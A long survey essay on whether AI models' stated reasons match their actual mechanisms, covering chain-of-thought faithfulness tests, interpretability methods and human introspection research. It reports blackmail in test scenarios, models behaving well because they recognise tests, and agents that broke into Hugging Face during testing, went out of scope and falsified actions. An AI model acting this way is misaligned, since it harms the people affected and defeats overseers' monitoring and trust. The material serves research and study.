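A useful step can also fail the test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that editing a single step in the reasoning of newer models had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to repetition, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. If a chain of thought works out the same total twice, deleting only one of the calculations changes nothing, although the model may need at least one of them. Debrief would have had the same trouble with the agent that was low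 on both fuel and ammunition.

A model can also restore what someone has deleted. If a researcher removes a sentence and lets the model carry on, it may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deals with this by resampling:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before the sentence in question.
2. Let the model continue from there many times.
3. Count how many attempts it takes before the idea stops coming back.
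4. Compare what the model does when the idea is absent with what it does when the idea is present.

Macar applied this approach to test scenarios in which a model, acting as a company's assistant, sometimes resorts to blackmail. The chains of thought included sentences about self-preservation, which most readers would take to be the motive. Those sentences had little effect on whether the model carried out the blackmail, so a stated reason that makes the model look bad can have as little influence on its choice as one that makes it look good.

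Macar also found that sentences written into the reasoning by hand had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model produced itself. This is a reason for caution about the earlier tests, because the model would often never have written the inserted mistakes.

### Preferences that researchers put there

Hints and edits can show that a reason is missing or idle, but most of what drove the answer remains unknown. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got round this by training known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented the preferences of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and Macbeth took the condo with the higher weighted total,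 just as the delivery robot chose its routes. The models learned from 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had them make 50 new choices for each character, and worked out from these which weights the models were really using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports matched the weights perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated:

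| Stage at which the model gave its reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that the reports account for, and for GPT-4o it rose from about 29% to 55%. Common sense can't explain this result, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the original models' guesses were nearly useless. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations.

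The training on accurate reports used half the characters, and the test used the other half. The training also helped with choices for new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Learning the choices may have produced two separate habits: choosing by certain weights and reporting those weights when asked. The reports would be accurate either way, at least for a while. But if later training changed the choices without changing the descriptions, the reports would go out of date, like JEMAH's descriptions of its rules.

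The experiment is also easier for the models than real use, because they answered a direct question about five listed attributes and were not offered a plausible false reason. It shows that a model can report something about its own preferences, while the hint tests measure whether it does so unprompted.

### When the working has to be on paper

Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that planted hints make chains of thought look less informative than they are. A hint such as "the answer is C" requires no working, so it can sway a model without leaving a trace in the text. But a model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

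The METR group therefore made the hints hard to use. If a hint gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation, a model that can't do the calculation in one go has to write it out visibly. In the group's experiments, models almost never managed to use a difficult hint without showing the work. This fits Lanham's results, in which the chain of thought mattered most for algebra.

Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the hints were simple, so both results can be right.

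A chain of thought is probably better evidence about a long plan than about a quick judgement. An agent that has to work through 20 steps to break into a computer will probably write most of them out. A model that refuses a loan because of the applicant's address can do so without writing out any steps, and could then give the applicant's debts as the reason. Even for a long plan, the text may show how the agent went about it without showing why it started.

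A more capable model may not need to write anything down for some tasks that a weaker model has to work through in writing. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations on different grounds. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

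score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, covering medicine, employment, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. Scores varied a lot by subject, averaging 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

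Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, since any sensible explanation might help a predictor. The models' own explanations helped more in every model family. The gap was largest for the GPT-5 models, at 35.9% against 31.7%, and smallest for Google's Gemma 3 models, at 35.0% against 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It probably is, but the unrelated model's explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to a model that had only the question and the answer.

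About 6% to 9% of explanations from the larger models, and 15% of those from the smallest, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that with equal numbers it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

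They also argue that hint tests are becoming less useful because advanced models no longer follow the hints. The models Young tested still followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average, although the hints were blunt and the models weren't the most advanced available.

*From Plausible to Actionable* takes nearly the opposite view, that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A model's explanation can improve predictions because the model knows in general how similar models behave, even if it has no access to what happened on this occasion. Only the small advantage over outsiders is relevant to introspection. The scores are also averages, so they are of little use to someone who has one explanation of one decision, such as a loan refusal.

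### How well people do

People aren't very reliable about their own reasons either. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which was the best. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

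In another study, students memorised lists of word pairs, some of which included the pair "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make students more likely to say Tide when later asked to name a detergent brand. On average across the word pairs, students gave the expected answer about 20% of the time, compared with 10% without the pairs. They tended to explain an answer like Tide by saying that it was well known or that their mothers used it.

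Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behavior with the same theories an onlooker would use. In several experiments, participants' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard the situation described. Mayne's comparison of models with outsiders is essentially the same test, and the models did slightly better on it than Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

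In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed at once in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Otherwise, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man mentioned earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

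This effect is called choice blindness. It shows that people can give reasons for a choice without access to what caused it. Their reasons may still be right when nobody has swapped the photographs, but the accounts of swapped and unswapped choices were so alike that a listener couldn't have told them apart.

Later critics thought that such studies made people look worse than they are:

- Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that effects like these appear only when a researcher compares many people. A single shopper who makes one choice has no way of detecting them.
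- Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may not have been the real cause. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair that was at least as good as the last, the comparison drove the choice, and they were right to deny that position did.
- Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, with an interviewer who helped some participants to recall how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without the help.

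People also do fairly well on the kind of question that Plunkett and colleagues asked GPT-4o. In a 2025 study by Adam Morris and colleagues, the weights people reported had a correlation of about 0.80 with the weights they used, the highest for people that Plunkett's team knows of. The models that Plunkett's team trained came close to that, although the tasks were different.

### Reading motives after the Hugging Face attack

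In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said the agents did it to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the automatic scorer worked.

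The log of actions fits either motive, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would search the same private datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The agents wrote at length about the scorer, and many were already convinced that their exercise was impossible, so they would not have expected to find a proper solution to steal. Checking the stated reasons against what the agents believed gives stronger evidence than the stated reasons alone.

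Some of the reasoning is frank. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also found that the agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, even though they wrote openly there about cheating. That makes it less likely that they wrote these reasons to impress a reader. But Macar's blackmail study shows that even incriminating sentences can have no effect on a model's choice.

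Finding out whether the impossible task or the example of its peers influenced that agent would require running it again with a task it could do, or without the peers. The investigators couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. METR's account of the motives therefore rests mainly on reading the transcripts, which were so long that the investigators had to rely on agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading.

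METR acknowledges that this weakens its conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. The records had gaps, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although as far as METR could see, they did this only in small tests. The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. They did not investigate how the agents came to behave this way during training.

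## Can the reasons be read from inside a neural network?

METR's investigators mostly had to judge the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. Anyone who runs a neural network can also save every number it calculates on the way to its output. This record leaves nothing out and, like MYCIN's history tree, comes from the same process as the choice, but it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn those numbers into something closer to a rule trace, in which a person can see what led to what.

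### Units that stand for something

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

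Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. To measure how strongly a direction is present, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the pattern and add up the results. Suppose the list had only two numbers and the pattern for "Texas" was (0.6, 0.8):

- Activations of (3, 1) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.
- Activations of (1, −1) give 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2.

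With a threshold of 1, "Texas" is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Researchers call a unit like this a feature.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, find features by training a second network to imitate the neurons in a model's layers while using as few features as possible at a time. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A person labels a feature only after training, by reading samples of text on which it is active.

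### From features to a graph

An attribution graph uses arrows to show which features influenced which others while the model processed one text. The number on each arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second, and a feature's input is the sum of the numbers on the arrows leading to it. The delivery robot's route scores use the same arithmetic. The sums work only because Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention fixed. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point.

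Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and the pruned graph still explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph did. A person then groups similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Haiku. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both routes at once.

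The graph describes the second network, which is a surrogate for part of the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller model's neurons with the surrogate, the next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts, excluding very easy ones. For each graph, they therefore add corrections that make the output match the original model's exactly. But a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason, as the decision tree did when it predicted the delivery robot's turns from the crowds.

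Researchers check a graph by intervening in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, which they had found using a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This test changes a step in the model's reasoning while keeping the question the same, whereas Debrief removed facts from the agent's situation.

These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers often push a feature well below zero instead of switching it off, which may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try the change over several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. The results are good evidence that a step matters, but not of how much it matters.

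### How Claude added 36 and 59

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Haiku gets the right answer, 95, without writing anything down, and its graph shows a different method:

1. One path handles rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. Another path handles last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
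3. The two paths combine to produce 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

The model's account is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but its claim about carrying is false. The graph alone would be weak evidence of this, because the features miss part of the calculation, which could include a carrying step. An intervention provides stronger evidence. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry from the ones. But when Ameisen and colleagues disrupted the whole last-digit path by suppressing the features for the final 6, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact,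 so the rough total evidently didn't depend on a carry.

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the answers the model gave with a digit suppressed. With the 6 suppressed, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But with the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given a number ending in 2.

The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. In one, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model wrote 1998. The feature therefore works a little like MYCIN's rules, which applied wherever their conditions held.

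### A question for a pregnant patient

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a task close to MYCIN's. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances.

MYCIN asked a question because a rule needed the answer. Haiku's graph has a similar structure. The patient's details activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word wasn't in the text. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms, including visual problems. The model's candidate diagnoses also included disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features,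 the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

Haiku's written rationale also named pre-eclampsia, so the stated reason matched the mechanism. In another case, the model proposed asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain. Its rationale mentioned acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood. Features for that condition did contribute to the question, but they received only weak input from his symptoms, and the graph couldn't show what else had activated them.

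Tests with planted hints show only that a model used a hint, but graphs can show how. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a user suggested an answer to a calculation Haiku couldn't do, the model worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to the user's answer.

### The prompts that stayed unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model did.

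Attention is one of the main gaps in the method. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. That step happened through attention, which the method takes as given. Researchers have since found a way to trace attention to pairs of features, one at the token the model is working on and one at the token it draws from.

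The graph also contains "error nodes" wherever the surrogate fails to reproduce the model's activations. These nodes influence other features but have no label or visible cause. In one example, a user disguised a request for a password-stealing program with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

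Sometimes a model acts because a feature is inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, and the model answers when a familiar name turns them off. A graph of active features omits this reason unless someone already suspects it and adds the inactive feature. MYCIN's history tree was better in this respect because it recorded the rules that failed.

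Features can also be too narrow to serve as reasons. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of them.

Researchers outside Anthropic use the method too. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by a group that includes people from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

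### Chess plans without names

A person can label a feature only by recognising what it responds to. That may be impossible for some of the concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't:

1. They looked for directions in the network's activations that fit a set of constraints. For example, a direction might have to be stronger along the moves AlphaZero preferred than along moves it rejected. Of the directions that fit, they took the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This total is 1.4 for the pattern (0.6, 0.8), and keeping it small removes irrelevant information.
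2. They kept only directions with information that was in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI agent that didn't know it, and kept those that helped the agent with a task.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

Four top grandmasters then tried the puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one puzzle, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side.

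Four players are too few to give a reliable estimate of the improvement, and some of it may have come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style. The test with the second agent shows that a concept is useful, but it doesn't show that the concept caused any particular move by AlphaZero.

The grandmasters learned concepts that had no names. Schut and colleagues write that passing on such knowledge may require new language, and that they avoided this problem by relying on the players' ability to generalise from examples. The researchers could relate the new concepts to ones that people had already labelled, and the players' comments suggested that they understood the plans. But if a program explained its move by giving the strength of an unnamed direction, most listeners couldn't use the explanation, even though it would be faithful. A grandmaster who has studied the puzzles is a bit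 like Clancey's physicians, who could follow a rule without being able to say why it worked.

### Training a model to read activations

Labelling features by hand is slow, so some researchers train a language model to put activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The method works like this:

1. Run the model under study on a text and save its activations at one layer.
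2. Write a question for the second model, the oracle, with some placeholder tokens in it. Add the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders.
3. Train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came next or what instructions the model had received.
4. Test it on questions whose answers are not in the text that the model was reading.

The oracle is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model it reads. It works from that model's calculations, unlike the network that explained *Frogger* moves. But an oracle is still a language model, and it can fill a gap with a plausible guess.

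Researchers check for this with facts they have planted. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) used models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it, and asked oracles to recover the word. An oracle's answer comes with no measure of confidence, so they compared five ways of estimating one, with 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles. Listing the possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one gave the most accurate answers on every oracle, and its confidence scores best separated right answers from wrong ones. But someone who wants to know why a model did something unexpected often has no such list.

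A correct answer can also be misleading. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, point out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer by reading it. Its answer would then contain only what a person could have inferred from the text. They also report that oracles make things up and give vague answers. They made four changes to the training, such as supplying activations from more layers, and published a set of tests called AObench. The changes made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

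Oracles can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words. Further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, so its failure to mention a motive is only weak evidence that the motive is absent.

Even when an oracle is right, its answer shows only that the information was present inside the model. To find out whether that information affected the choice, researchers still have to remove it and see whether the model chooses differently.

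### Words a model is ready to write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a second model. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if its activations changed slightly. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to find what the activations tend to lead to in general. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

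word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *J* is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and *U* is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did so, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the reply. In some safety tests, the lens produced "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

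Gurnee and colleagues' main claim is that a small set of word-like representations, which they call the J-space, also carries the model's deliberate reasoning. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the representations the training had added largely undid the improvement.

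Plunkett's experiment left open the possibility that a model had learned separately to make choices and to describe them. In that last result, changing how the model would describe itself also changed what it did. This is good evidence that its self-descriptions and its choices are connected, at least for principles of this kind.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can use it. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of these experts, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they disclose that they wrote their commentary over several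 rounds of discussion with an Anthropic researcher, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore less independent than an ordinary review.

The comparison has limits, some of which Gurnee and colleagues list. In the brain, the workspace depends on signals that loop back, while the sharing they found happens in a single pass through the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

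Other limits matter more for explaining choices. The basic lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, so a habit such as favouring option (A) might never appear there. The lens also produces a list of words without grammar. If "fake" appears while a model reads an email, the lens doesn't show whether the word applies to the email, the sender or the whole situation.

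### Beside a MYCIN trace

Of these methods, the attribution graph comes closest to a rule trace, because it shows steps and how they connect:

| | MYCIN's trace | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Is it complete? | Nearly, for decisions made by rules, but it omits conditions after the first false one | No, it covers a fraction of the calculation and takes attention as given |
| Do its units have human names? | Yes, from phrases that people wrote in advance | Often, but people add the names afterwards and some features never get one |
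| Can someone test it by intervening? | Yes, by changing an answer or a rule and running the program again | Yes, by suppressing or swapping features, with roughly the predicted results |
| How much labour does it take? | A great deal to write the rules, then almost none for each explanation | A great deal to train the surrogate, then hours for each short text |

The names researchers give to features can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 represented a sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list of cases exists for "pre-eclampsia" or "harmful request". MYCIN's phrases could also mislead, but a programmer could look up exactly what each function tested.

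Interventions are also less exact in a network. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

Tracing a neural network's reasons takes longer than asking MYCIN, which could answer WHY while the doctor waited. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when their method works, a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking that picture takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, while a modern chain of thought can run to thousands.

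MYCIN's rules and Haiku's graph show how each system reaches an answer, but neither has to explain why the method works. The rules left out their medical justification, and the graph doesn't show why a rough total and a last digit are enough to add two numbers. They are enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The nearest such number to 92 is 95, so the method works as long as the rough total is less than 5 away from the true one. If the rough total had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the model would presumably have been wrong by ten. A person can work this out from the graph and use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model needn't represent the reason anywhere, because training only had to favour whatever produced the right answers.

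## Do explanations help people predict an agent and trust it correctly?

An explanation can match an agent's mechanism exactly and still be no use to the person who reads it. To find out whether explanations are useful, researchers give them to some people, withhold them from others, and compare the results. They measure at least four different outcomes. For the delivery robot and a porter who works with it, these would be:

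| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask people to rate explanations or choose between them | The porter likes the robot's answers |
| Prediction | Ask people what the agent will do in a given situation | The porter knows which way the robot will turn |
| Joint performance | Count how often the person and the agent together get the right result | More parcels arrive on time |
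| Reliance | Compare how often people accept right advice and wrong advice | The porter overrules the robot when its map is out of date, and otherwise leaves it alone |

An explanation can affect how satisfied people are, how well they predict the agent, and whether they trust it correctly, and it can improve one of these while making another worse. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, and much of the early evidence is about what people wanted or would accept.

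### What doctors and auditors wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give medical advice. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 worked at or were affiliated with Stanford's medical school. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second from last, at −0.45.

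This makes some sense, because doctors don't expect human specialists to be infallible either, and a doctor who can question advice can also reject it. But the survey recorded what doctors thought they would want, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. It couldn't show whether explanations would help them recognize which advice to reject. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that explanations be "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive explanation is a disadvantage when the advice is wrong.

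In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. It gave the three kinds of explanation that Clancey had distinguished: a trace of the rules, a justification for them, and the program's strategy. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most, which supports Clancey's view that a trace leaves out what people most need. But the study measured acceptance, which is good only if the advice is sound. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check, but a convincing justification for a wrong conclusion could also do the most harm in those fields.

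People also like explanations to be simple. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated different presentations of a model's risk estimates for four patient profiles. One presentation showed the raw rules behind the estimate, and another listed the contributing factors with a percentage for each. Participants found the simplified output significantly easier to interpret. The paper suggests that simplifying didn't make the content less accurate, but ratings can't show that. A percentage beside "blood pressure", for example, leaves out the level at which the rule starts to apply.

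*Rules or Weights?* (2026) makes a similar point about weights in general. They show people which factors have more influence but not how to change the decision, whereas an if-then rule gives the threshold for changing it. According to the paper, though, it is still unsettled whether people find rules or weights easier to interpret.

People also differ in what they ask for. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) summarises two earlier studies that seem to disagree. In one, people using systems based on decision trees wanted to know why the system had done something and why it hadn't done something else, especially when it behaved unexpectedly. In the other, experienced players watching an agent play the strategy game *StarCraft II* preferred to be told what was happening rather than why. The game has so many possible actions that the players were missing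 important events, and they could hardly ask why something had happened if they hadn't seen it.

### Predicting with the rules on the screen

Some prediction studies let people look at a description of the agent's whole policy while they predict what the agent will do. These studies mainly test how easy the description is to read, but that matters for rule-based agents, whose rules can fill many pages.

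Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a set of rules make it hard to use. They wrote rules about what food or medicine to recommend to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or answer a counterfactual question about whether it would still be correct if one fact changed.

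The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. They expected longer rules to slow people down. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and this pattern held for both food and medicine and across all three tasks. If the delivery robot's rules define a "busy period" as any market day or any weekday before nine, and four other rules use the term, the rules are shorter but the reader has one more idea to keep in mind. MYCIN's rules used many such terms. Its doctors already knew most of them, but not the special meanings that "significance" had acquired.

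In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether contrastive explanations, which may be shorter than complete ones, help people predict the moves of Bob, an agent in a maze. Participants first memorised the policy of another player, Alice, who goes up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used decision trees to predict Bob's next move. A complete tree always gave Bob's action, while a contrastive tree gave it only where he differed from Alice and otherwise indicated that he did the same as her.

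Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant saw both kinds of tree in every combination of sizes:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster to use? | Which did people find easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
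| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

Accuracy was fairly high, between 72% and 92%, and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree, even when the contrastive trees were half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort.

This result is compatible with Miller's claim that people want contrastive explanations. Miller was writing about someone who asks why one event happened and already has a foil in mind. In the maze study, the researchers supplied the foil, and the trees had to cover every square. A foil can shorten the explanation of a single action, as it did in Winikoff's study, but it shortens a description of a whole policy less because that description must cover every situation.

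The study also excluded 36 of its 87 recruits because they needed more than two attempts to get the practice questions right. The results come from people who read trees reasonably well, and many others evidently find even small trees difficult. The researchers were interested in trained agents, but Bob's policies were randomly generated rules. That let the trees match the policies almost perfectly, but it also left Bob without a goal from which people could guess what he would do.

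### Predicting from past explanations

Predicting an agent after seeing only explanations of its past choices is harder, but it is closer to working with one. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested this in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). More than 200 participants saw examples of a simple system at work, with different types of explanation, and then took a test on how it behaved. Answers to "why" questions helped people understand the system better and trust it more. People who received "why not" answers understood it less well but still performed adequately.

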